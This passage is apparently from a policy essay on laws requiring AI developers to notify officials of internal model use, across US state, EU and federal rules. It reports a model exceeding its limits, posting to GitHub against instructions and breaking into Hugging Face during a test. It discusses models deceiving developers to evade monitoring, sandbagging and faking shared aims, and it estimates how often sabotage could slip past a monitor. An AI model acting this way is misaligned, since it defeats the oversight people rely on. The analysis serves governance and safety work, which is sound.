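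Most incidents with unreleased models would probably not qualify. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A third category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The only category that does not require harm covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This category excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

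OpenAI's two incidents of 2026 show how hard these words are to apply. No one was physically hurt when a model posted results to GitHub against instructions, or when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The company would have had to decide whether getting around a restriction is deception, and whether each incident revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The exception for evaluations might not have helped it in the Hugging Face case, since a test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to elicit deceit. Careful lawyers could disagree about whether either incident was reportable.

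### New York and Illinois

Lawmakers rewrote New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, originally a different kind of law, to follow California's closely. Governor Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended version, requires large developers to send a summary of the risks from internal use every three months to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

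New York made some useful changes. A developer that wants a different schedule must get the office's agreement. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. (The clause exempting the summaries from public records requests refers to the wrong section of the Act, which looks like a drafting slip, though a requester's lawyer might make something of it.)

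New York requires AI developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. This rule is better drafted than the one for US intelligence agencies because developers cannot gain time by putting off a conclusion. The agencies' 14 days start only once they have determined that an activity is reportable.

From 2027, the Act also requires large developers to have a current disclosure statement on file before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement must list the company's names and offices, its major owners and three people whom officials can contact, but it need not identify any models. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes.

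The office might be able to change this without new legislation. The statute requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", so the office might ask for a list of the frontier models in internal use. A company that started using a new model would then have to update its statement, because that would be a material change. This would bring New York close to the kind of notice that the covert action model suggests. Developers would probably argue that the legislature meant only a business registration, and the other items the statute lists, such as addresses and shareholders, would support that reading. The Act also covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

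Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a similar written report, sent to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security every three months or on another schedule that the state agrees to. BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, adds that developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, file disclosure statements and pay fees, and that the law exempts some of this information from public records requests. The main new requirement is an annual independent audit from 2028, which neither of the other states requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

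From January 2027, a large developer may have to send similar summaries to two emergency agencies and a financial regulator, possibly on three different schedules. A summary sent to one state's agency will not automatically go to agencies in other states or to the federal government.

### Whether European law covers internal models

The EU's AI Act sets safety duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) is a guide for laboratory staff, published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It explains that these duties apply to companies that used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless regulators grant a waiver. That threshold is a tenth of the American one. Companies can comply by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety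 chapter, while Meta has declined and must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. According to the guide, enforcement starts in August 2026.

The Code requires two main documents. A Safety and Security Framework describes a company's general approach, much as the American frameworks do. A Model Report gives far more detail, including a particular model's capabilities and evaluation results, but it isn't due until the company places the model on the market.

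Signatories must also report serious incidents to the European AI Office. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the problem. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face fits these categories more easily than California's, if the rules cover the model.

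Several parts of the EU AI Act suggest that it might not cover models used only inside the company that developed them. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to companies "placing on the market" a model, but it mentions "putting into service" only for AI systems, meaning a model together with the software and tools around it. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before either event. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems made and used solely for scientific research. A company using an unreleased model to design its successor could plausibly cite all four.

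Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) answers these objections. Employees usually use a model with access to code, tools and company data, which makes it part of an AI system, and the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as on the market once its provider has built it into such a system. On this reading, Article 2(8) exempts only what happens before employees start using the system.

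Apollo also reads the exemption for scientific research narrowly, because the Act separates such research from research aimed at products. Apollo borrows a test from EU chemicals law, under which scientific research means controlled, laboratory-scale work that does not serve to develop a product. A model built to study how models work might qualify, but one that helps develop the next commercial chatbot would not.

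This is a careful argument, and Apollo acknowledges that the question remains open. But Recital 97 supports it less than it appears to. The recital also exempts a provider from the duties when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It then adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which seems to restore the duties for the models at issue here. A recital can guide a court but does not bind it. Apollo's reading also requires some connection with Europe, such as staff there who use the system or its output. A developer that kept a model inside its California offices would have a much stronger case that the Act does not apply.

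Kwon and Casper largely accept Apollo's view that most internal models in operational use fall within the Act, but they also write that European regulators would not receive Model Reports for purely internal systems. These positions are hard to reconcile, because Recital 97 brings an internal model within the Act by treating it as already on the market, and developers must file a Model Report when they place a model on the market. If Apollo is right, European law may already require a detailed filing on an individual model at about the time its internal use begins.

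### Two bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on September 29, 2025. It had not become law by September 2026, when CNA found no federal statute aimed specifically at companies such as OpenAI. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI systems for dangers that include scheming and loss of control. According to Kwon and Casper, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, which is more than any state can demand under the laws described above.

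However, the bill leaves a large gap for internal use. It forbids a developer that has not taken part in the programme to deploy a system, but defines "deploy" as releasing it or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban would not affect a company that kept its system to itself. Kwon and Casper argue that such a company could ignore the duty to take part for years, until an employee spoke up or the company decided to release the system. Officials also cannot request the weights of a model they have never heard of, so the bill would give them the most power over models they already know about.

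The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers internal use. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a legislative record from that September, shows that the House referred the bill to committee on the day it was introduced and had taken no further action.

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Large developers would send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another schedule the Under Secretary accepted. The Under Secretary would have to review each summary, which California's law does not require. Developers would also have to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally, while California's requirement applies only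 to decisions to use a model "extensively".

The FRONTIER Act's incident rules are much broader than California's. Loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was hurt, as would theft of its weights, and developers would have 72 hours to report. Under the bill, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable. The bill's ban on false statements is narrower, though. California forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk in general, while the bill's ban covers only the report that accompanies a model's release. Officials would have to use some other law against a company that lied in its internal-use summary.

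One provision looks much like a finding. A developer normally has to publish a report on a model before or when it deploys it. If it deploys the model under confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security, it may delay publication if it sends the report to the Under Secretary no later than deployment. The government would then have a written, confidential account of the model by the time anyone outside the company used it. But "deploy" again means giving the model to a third party, so a developer could use this option when it secretly gave a model to a defence contractor, and would not have to send such a report when thousands of its own employees started using the same model.

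The bill would also displace the state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, lists the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets of a clause that bars states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Developers would then report to one federal recipient, and state attorneys general could choose to receive copies. The federal government would gain information about internal use that it now lacks, but states could no longer require more, for instance by adding model names to New York's disclosure statement.

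### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, SB 53, RAISE and the Risk Evaluation Act in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law and before the FRONTIER Act existed. They found three gaps that could leave internal models without oversight: unclear scope, outdated assessments, and regulators' lack of independent information.

They object that the California and New York statutes never define "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on a model's output. The objection is fair for the frameworks but matters less for the three-monthly summaries, which both statutes require for internal use of any extent. A more serious problem is that neither statute defines "internal use", so a developer could describe several months of productive work as testing.

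The size thresholds leave another gap, for companies that keep their models secret instead of selling them. California and New York count revenue, so a well-funded laboratory that sold almost nothing would owe no summary, however powerful its private model. The FRONTIER Act's main test is spending, with a threshold of $1 billion on AI development over three years, but it also requires more than $50 million in revenue over the same period, so a company funded entirely by investors would still be exempt. California may eventually revise its definitions. The California Department of Technology must recommend any changes by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, and must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered.

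Assessments can become outdated because a company can change an internal model whenever it likes. Customers expect a released model to stay fairly stable, but nobody outside the company depends on an internal one. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily throughout February while connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be far more capable, even though no single change looked important enough to report. The company might also have made several copies for different purposes, each developing differently.

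The EU Code goes furthest towards solving this. It requires signatories to update a Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because the model has gained access to more tools. The company still decides what is material. In the FRONTIER Act, a "substantial modification" means a significant change in how a model is deployed, so a change confined to the company's internal copy would not count. Covert action law is stricter on paper, because the President must report a significant change to an approved operation in the same way as a new finding.

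The lack of independent information is the most serious of the three gaps. Officials will learn from New York's registration which companies are developing frontier models, but not which models those companies have. The summaries contain a company's conclusions without the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper found nothing in the California or New York laws that would let officials check those conclusions. Incident reports describe failures after they happen, so officials have no information about normal internal use to compare them with. Illinois's audits and the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers address this criticism, although the verifiers would work only with the largest developers.

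### What California has received

Developers can already file incident reports and internal-use summaries through a secure portal linked from the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The page does not give the number of summaries received or name the companies that sent them.

The public may never learn much more from the state. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the safety incidents it has reviewed, but nothing requires it to mention the summaries, or even how many it received. Congress sometimes discovers, and occasionally announces, that a covert action went unreported, but Californians have no comparable way to find out whether the duty to file summaries is working. The state could publish the number of filings and the dates they arrived without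 revealing anything about a model.

### The existing duties beside a finding

The most consistent difference from a finding is that no named executive has to sign the internal-use summary. California's and New York's statutes do not require it, and the FRONTIER Act would not either, so the person who decided to use the model internally could remain anonymous. The FRONTIER Act would, however, require outside auditors and verifiers to sign and certify their own reports. In the table, "bill" marks a proposal that is not law.

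| Filing | Written? | Signed by a responsible officer? | Filed before use? | Specific to one model? | Confidential? | Backed by a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action finding | Yes | Yes, by the President | Normally | Covers one operation or programme | Yes | Not in section 3093 |
| California summary (SB 53) | Yes | No | No, periodic | No | Yes | Yes |
| New York summary (RAISE) | Yes | No | No, periodic | No | Yes | Yes |
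| Illinois summary (SB 315) | Yes | Apparently not | No, periodic | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU Model Report | Yes | Apparently not | Before market release; disputed for internal use | Yes | Largely | Yes |
| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | No regular filing; materials on request | Apparently not | Only before outside release | Yes | Unclear | Ban on outside release |
| FRONTIER Act summary (bill) | Yes | No | No, periodic | No | Yes | Yes |
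| FRONTIER Act confidential early filing (bill) | Yes | No | By the time a third party gets the model; never for internal use | Yes | Until a non-confidential release | Yes |

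## What would trigger a notice, what it would say and who would sign it

A covert action has a clear starting point, because officials may not begin until the President approves it, but internal use of an AI model may not have one. Engineers try an early version, colleagues borrow it for a coding task, someone connects it to the test servers, and a few weeks later people depend on it. Kwon and Casper observe that a model can go from experiment to daily reliance without any single moment that clearly counts as deployment. A law that requires notice of internal use therefore has to name the event that triggers the duty to notify.

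Identifying when internal use begins can be hard, but the difficulty is easy to exaggerate. Frontier models are expensive to run and companies guard the weights, so someone usually has to grant access. Anthropic, for example, could give the exact date on which internal use of Claude Mythos Preview began. OpenAI's research prototype is a harder case because it helped break into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone would have said that the company was "using" it.

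### Which companies would file

Legislators first have to decide who must give notice. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large developers as organisations rather than particular models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only illustrative. Their main argument is that a company's spending changes more slowly than its technology, and that officials can follow spending without technical training.

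A spending test would also catch a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, which the revenue tests in California and New York miss. Anthropic has suggested a framework that uses both tests. As Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it, the framework would cover a developer of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research spending exceeds $1 billion.

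A company that spends $1 billion in a year might start using a dozen models in that time, so the law still has to specify which of them require a notice, and when.

### Training compute

The simplest trigger is the one that US laws already use to define a frontier model, the number of computing operations used in training. A developer knows this number before its staff start work with the finished model, so a notice could be due before the first day of use. Outsiders can estimate it roughly by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each can perform per second, the fraction of that speed the company achieves, and the length of the training run in seconds. A company with 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, that achieves 40% of that speed would perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^26 in about 145 days. An official who knew the size of the data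 centre could at least tell whether the company might have crossed that threshold.

But training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1, a September 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers. Giving such a model more time to think improves its performance without further training. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. A company could also run hundreds of small models together on one task without any of them reaching that threshold.

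How to count the computing used in training is also open to argument. Companies use models to write training data for other models, and it is unclear whether the computing spent on that data belongs in the total. Training runs also fail and restart from a saved copy, and it is unclear whether to count the repeated part twice. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, its successor might need so little computing that it is not covered, even though it is more dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions have too many possible answers, and that a company with a model near the threshold will choose the ones that keep it below.

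They also expect the threshold to cover too many models as computing gets cheaper. That is a serious objection to a licensing regime, where each covered model requires months of work. It matters less for a short notice, as long as officials don't receive so many that they stop reading them.

### Measured capability

A capability trigger would require notice when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as find and exploit unknown software flaws without help. This trigger is closest to what officials care about, and it would cover a small but skilful model. OpenAI has called for mandatory "capability-based" national regulation.

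Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such a trigger gives developers a reason not to test their models. A company could avoid crossing the cyber threshold, and so avoid sending a notice, by never running the cyber test. Companies now do most of the testing, so a rule that discouraged it could leave government knowing less than before. Dangerous abilities may also appear partway through training, when they are hardest to measure.

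Even a diligent company has to use a good deal of judgment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California and EU rules, sorts models into three tiers for most risks. At the highest cyber tier, a model equipped with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. But the tests measure only proxies for such abilities, and the framework describes the final decision as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. Most of its tiers for loss of control are still exploratory. An outsider with access to the model could rerun the tests, but could hardly prove that a holistic judgment was wrong.

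OpenAI's framework also contains a partial remedy. The company reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. If a law adopted that rule, an untested model would count as dangerous, and a developer could avoid filing only by producing evidence that the model was below the threshold. The developer could still choose easy tests, and the model might deliberately underperform on them, which researchers call sandbagging.

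Maheshwari and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, use a relative threshold instead of an absolute one. Their reporting standard covers an internal system if it poses a higher risk than anything the same developer has released to the public. The system might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have been trained in a new way that makes its aims harder to check, such as a model that reasons in strings of numbers instead of readable words. The threshold changes as the technology advances, and it covers a "helpful-only" copy of a public model, which a compute threshold would treat as the same model. But a company that released something dangerous would raise its own threshold and have to send fewer notices afterwards.

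### The work the model does

A third approach is to base the trigger on the model's job rather than its size or test scores. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines an internally deployed model as one that performs "privileged tasks", which shape the developer's own research or infrastructure. These include AI research, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core systems. The definition covers a model that customers can also use, because the risk comes from what the model can alter inside the company.

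Kwon and Casper discuss a similar trigger, based on whether the company relies on the system for consequential work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. They consider such tests well targeted but hard to verify, since regulators would depend on what companies reported. A company could describe months of productive work as an experiment, and that might be partly true.

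A trigger based on access would be harder to evade than one based on purpose. People can disagree about whether a team "relies" on a model, but whether the model has credentials to change training code, copy weights or start a training run is a fact that is normally recorded. An auditor could compare those records with the notices. An access trigger would also cover many tests, whatever the company called them, because the duty to notify would depend on what the model could access.

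Any list of tasks or systems will miss some uses, however. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on financial markets. Charnock and colleagues' list doesn't include trading, or an executive's private use of a model to manipulate opponents. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can foresee the important uses of general-purpose AI, and they warn that rules about use tend to grow in scope. Under one Texas bill, they argue, a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media. That danger is smaller here because the duty would fall on a handful of developers. A list of tasks would still need a general clause to cover uses that nobody thought of.

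### Total internal use

The last option is to require a notice when the total computing a company uses for inference (running a model after training) passes a limit. Kwon and Casper suggest that a cumulative limit would be harder to game than a test of function, though it might not track risk closely. A major advantage is that it would set a definite date for the notice even when the change is gradual.

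A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in the model) for each token, or word fragment, it processes. If a model uses 200 billion parameters at a time, each token takes about 4 × 10^11 operations. If the law set the limit at 10^24 operations, the company would reach it after 2.5 trillion tokens. At 50 billion tokens a day, that would take 50 days, eight days longer than the period between the start of Mythos Preview's internal use and the publication of its system card. The company would reach a limit ten times lower in five days, but a thorough round of testing might reach it as well.

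Splitting the work between two slightly different copies of a model, each with its own meter, would stretch the count to 100 days at the same total rate, so the law would have to add up the computing used by all versions. Only someone with access to the company's computing records could check the total. The worst weakness is that people can do harm with little computing. One employee with a helpful-only model could do a great deal of damage in an evening while adding very little to the total.

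### Why "extensively internally" is not enough

Each trigger would miss some cases, but they miss different ones, so a workable rule might combine them. It might require a notice when staff outside the team that trained a covered model are allowed to use it for their work, when the model gains access to any system on a short list, or when its total use passes a limit, whichever comes first. The company would also have to file a notice before testing a model with reduced safeguards on a network from which it could reach the outside world, which would have covered OpenAI's prototype. The compute threshold would then serve only as a first filter, alongside a comparison with the developer's public models to catch small but capable ones.

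California and New York instead rely on the undefined phrase "extensively internally". Vague wording can last a long time. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that in 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and that four years later nobody has settled what makes an incident "critical" enough to report.

Companies interpret such duties for themselves. OpenAI says its framework's risk assessments apply to covered models it has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, for the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework may well satisfy the law, but an employee or official could not tell from that statement which internal models qualify.

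The IAPS standard uses three questions to decide when a developer must report on a model already in use. The developer first asks whether the system is in scope. If it is, the developer asks whether anything has undermined the safety argument in its last report. Any increase in risk counts, as does any significant, unforeseen incident. If the argument has been undermined, the developer files an update within 14 days, either a full report or a narrower one depending on how badly the argument is undermined. Finally, the developer asks whether three months have passed since its last report. If so, a quarterly report is due in any case, because small changes can add up.

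Minor changes, such as one new tool or a revised set of standing instructions, do not bring a system into scope by themselves. That is sensible, but whether a series of small changes requires an update depends on which earlier version the company uses for comparison. Suppose weekly retraining raises a model's score on a hacking test by two percentage points each time, and an increase of five points requires an update. If the company compares each version with the previous week's, it never has to file. If it compares each version with the one in its last notice, an update is due in the third week, when the increase reaches six points. A statute could specify in one sentence which version to use.

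The FRONTIER Act would leave much of the definition to officials, giving a new Under Secretary 180 days to write criteria for "substantial" changes to models (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Regulators can revise such criteria faster than Congress can amend a statute. But the criteria would need to include changes to a model's internal permissions, which the bill's own definition leaves out.

### What the notice would contain

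A finding is a short document, unlike most AI risk reports. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies write a system card before internal deployment and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. The card would give officials a lot of information, but a company might need weeks to finish it, and requiring one in advance would tempt everyone to accept delays. It would be better for the company to send a notice of a page or two before use begins and follow it with the longer risk report.

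The IAPS standard is the most detailed guide to what both documents should cover. Maheshwari and colleagues consider two sources of danger: a model that misbehaves on its own, and an employee or contractor who misuses it. For each, a developer gives evidence about means, motive and opportunity. The table lists some of the indicators they propose.

| Source of danger | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
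|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Scores on research and hacking tests; share of the company's real software tasks it can do; ability to reason out of sight | Behaviour when it appears to be unwatched; cheating on tasks; odd conduct in daily use | Systems it can change; amount of its code that nobody reviews; results when a model tries to defeat the safeguards |
| An insider | How much more the internal model helps with weapons than public models do; whether it refuses staff | Background checks; security violations; numbers of staff flagged | Number of people with each kind of access, including to versions without safety filters |

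Together, the evidence about means, motive and opportunity has to support an argument that internal use does not add meaningfully to the risk from AI systems the public already has. An argument that a model lacks the means to cause harm weakens as the model improves. Evidence about opportunity is strongest when people regularly test the safeguards by attacking them. According to IAPS, motive will matter most in the long run, because very capable models will have both the means and the opportunity. Motive is also the hardest of the three to establish, since models sometimes pretend to share their developers' aims. A short notice should therefore state which kind of evidence the company mainly relies on, so that a reader knows what would overturn the argument.

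Charnock and colleagues would also have developers disclose how long a model typically works without human direction (seconds, minutes, hours or days), what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and which uses the company forbids. They ask for the share of the company's internal inference that goes to internally deployed models, averaged over a month. A rising share would suggest that AI was doing more of the company's research.

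They concede that this last number could reveal a company's strategy, and that competitors who saw it might speed up their own automation. They propose publishing only summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted third parties. Maheshwari and colleagues likewise put the insider material in a separate confidential annex, because a description of how a company watches its staff would help a disloyal employee. They also recommend considering whether a misbehaving model might read what a company discloses. A notice that lists the monitoring on a model should therefore be stored where the model can't read it.

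Two further items come from covert action law. The notice should state the purpose of the internal use specifically enough to check later, just as a finding must identify its foreign policy objectives. It should also give a reason for secrecy and a date for reconsidering it. A President who limits a finding to eight members of Congress must give his reasons in writing, and a developer that wants officials to keep a model secret could reasonably do the same.

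### An invented notice and its update

The company, the model and every figure in this example are invented. Northgate files a notice on March 3, a week before its software engineers begin using a model called Heron. It files an update on May 12.

| Item | Notice of March 3 | Update of May 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Heron; 4 × 10^26 training operations; no release planned | Same model, retrained ten times |
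| Reason for filing | Staff outside the training team gain access on March 10 | Heron will be able to start training runs |
| Purpose | Write and test code for the next model | Also choose which experiments to run |
| Access | 640 staff; 22 can use a helpful-only version; 9 can copy the weights | 1,900 staff; other numbers unchanged |
| Longest unsupervised session | 6 hours | 30 hours |
| Safeguards removed | Internet filter allows two code-sharing sites | Small training runs no longer need human approval |
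| Test results | Monitor caught 46 of 50 planted attempts at sabotage | Monitor caught 41 of 50 |
| Tests omitted | Hidden reasoning; the company has no reliable test | Unchanged |
| Remaining risk | A subtle flaw in code could pass the monitor and the reviewers | Such a flaw could reach a new model before any person reads the code |
| Main safety argument | Limited opportunity | Weaker; staff now shut down every copy after one confirmed alarm |
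| Reason for secrecy | Disclosure would reveal a training method; review on June 1 | Unchanged |
| Signed by | Chief executive; head of research | Chief executive; head of research |

The March notice is short and leaves out what the company does after an alarm, which an official could usefully ask about. The monitor missed four attempts out of 50, or 8%. If Heron made ten separate attempts at sabotage, each with an 8% chance of going undetected, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.92^10, or about 57%. If staff shut the model down after the first alarm, it could succeed only if the monitor missed its first attempt, and the probability would be 8%. What a company does after an alarm therefore matters as much as how often the alarm works.

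The monitor seems to have become worse in the tests, but 50 attempts is a small sample. Four misses out of 50 are compatible with a true miss rate of about 2% to 19%, and nine misses with about 9% to 31%, so the difference could be chance. A reader should ask for a larger test before concluding that Heron has learned to evade the monitor.

Several of the changes in May look minor on their own. More people use the model, it works for longer, and it can start a few small jobs. But comparing them with the March column shows a system that chooses experiments, runs them and works for more than a day without direction. This comparison is the most useful part of the update, and it is possible only because the first notice recorded a starting point. It offers no protection, however, if Northgate made up the figures.

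### What a signature adds

The state summaries do not require a signature. If the notice required one, the person signing would have to learn enough to sign safely, and investigators would know whom to ask first after a failure.

The chief executive should sign the notice, because that role most resembles the President's. If only a safety manager signed, the chief executive could later say that nobody had explained the danger. But the chief executive may not know whether the test results are sound, so the person who ran the tests, or who decided to start using the model, should sign too. Kwon and Casper list personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems as a possible penalty, but stress that it would work only if someone discovered the lie.

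Congress imposed a similar requirement on public companies in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which it passed after accounting frauds at Enron, an energy company, and WorldCom, a telecommunications company. Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, had told Congress that he believed the company was financially strong when he left, a few months before it collapsed. Section 302 of the Act requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report and that, as far as they know, it contains no materially false statement. Section 906 adds a criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for an officer who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules, and up to 20 years if the false certification is wilful.

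The more original part of section 302 requires officers to certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and that they designed those controls so that important information reaches them. An executive who says "nobody told me" may therefore be admitting that this part of the certificate was false. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of earlier warning signs. A certificate that staff had a working way to bring such signs to the person signing might have helped, while one covering only the truth of a notice would not have.

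### Did executive certification work?

The evidence from accounting is mixed. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that American companies increasingly manipulated their earnings through accounting estimates until the Act passed in 2002, after which the practice fell sharply. As it fell, companies made more use of real business decisions to improve their figures, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward, which are harder for an auditor to challenge. AI developers might respond to a signed notice in the same way, making fewer false statements but putting more effort into arranging internal use so that no notice is due.

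The study cannot isolate the effect of signatures, because the same Act also created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to assess their internal controls, and executives had just watched Enron's auditor collapse. A narrower test came in the summer of 2002, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to certify their recent accounts under oath. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that the stock market barely reacted to whether a company's head had certified. Investors may already have known which companies to distrust. Officials reading about a secret model would not have that knowledge, so the result is only weak evidence against a signed notice.

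Prosecutors have rarely brought criminal charges under section 906, and the SEC usually brings false certification as one charge in a larger fraud case. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Scrushy argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count.

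His case shows that a signature rules out only some pleas of ignorance. An executive who signed a document can't claim he never saw it, but he can still say that it misled him too, and a criminal court has to be sure he knew it was misleading before convicting him. Civil liability for failing to maintain proper controls is easier to prove and probably more useful, even if it sounds less frightening.

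### The risk of boilerplate

A notice could have one fixed paragraph above the signatures and specific facts everywhere else. Critics of signed statements expect lawyers to take them over, and the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate is boilerplate, since the SEC prescribes its wording and officers may not alter it. This has done no obvious harm, because the certificate is attached to accounts whose figures differ from company to company.

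The danger of boilerplate is greatest in the sections on risk and safeguards, where "we maintain robust monitoring" would be true of almost any developer. Several rules in the IAPS standard would make such sentences harder to write. Maheshwari and colleagues ask for the strongest arguments against the company's own conclusion, a clear account of its uncertainty, and an explanation for any type of evidence it leaves out. They cite METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5, which stated openly that METR had skipped certain sabotage tests because the model's limited abilities made them unnecessary. A later reader can check whether that reason still holds for the next model. Requiring each update to list what has changed since the last notice would also help, because copied text would be easier to spot.

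Personal liability could still make notices less complete. The IAPS standard sets a deliberately low bar for mentioning odd behaviour, so that officials hear of warning signs before anyone knows what they mean. An executive who faces punishment for mistakes will want to leave out anything uncertain, and may prefer that staff not write it down. The law could reduce this pressure by punishing only false statements and knowing omissions, and by providing that a report of strange behaviour is not an admission of fault, though some lawyers would still advise against reporting it.

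## When a notice must be filed, and what to do about late ones

In the invented example, officials receive the Northgate notice a week before the engineers start work, so someone could still ask what happens after an alarm. If the same notice were filed in June, it would help an investigator but could no longer influence the decision. A law could require notice before use begins, with or without a waiting period, allow it within a fixed time after use begins, or rely on periodic summaries, as California does now.

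The table applies each rule to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff began using on February 24, 2026, 42 days before the company published its system card.

| Rule | Latest date for telling officials | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | February 24, before staff get access | The company has to predict how staff will use the model |
| Before use, then a 30-day wait | January 25 | The model may not be ready to describe so early |
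| Within 14 days after use begins | March 10 | Staff can use the model for two weeks before officials hear of it |
| Summary every 91 days | May 26 at worst | Officials may hear after the public does |

A company that files after it starts using a model can report what its staff did with it, which is more reliable than a forecast. But a model can do harm in its first days, and a company can delay the start of the 14-day period by calling its early use "testing". If it does this for three weeks, it has 35 days to file.

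Filing before use is a small burden if the notice is short. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before it let staff use Mythos Preview widely, and someone could have written a one- or two-page notice in that time. A waiting period is a much bigger burden. If Anthropic had been unable to file until February 24, a 30-day wait would have kept the model from its staff until March 26.

### Thirty days before a drug trial

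American drug companies, like companies planning large mergers, already accept a wait of this kind. Before testing a new drug on people, a company must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold" or lets the trial start sooner. The 2025 text, in FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*, adds that nobody may give the drug to a human subject until the application is in effect.

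If the FDA does nothing for 30 days, the company may begin the trial without approval, so a slow official cannot delay it indefinitely. The agency also tells the company in writing when it received the application, which leaves little room for argument about the date.

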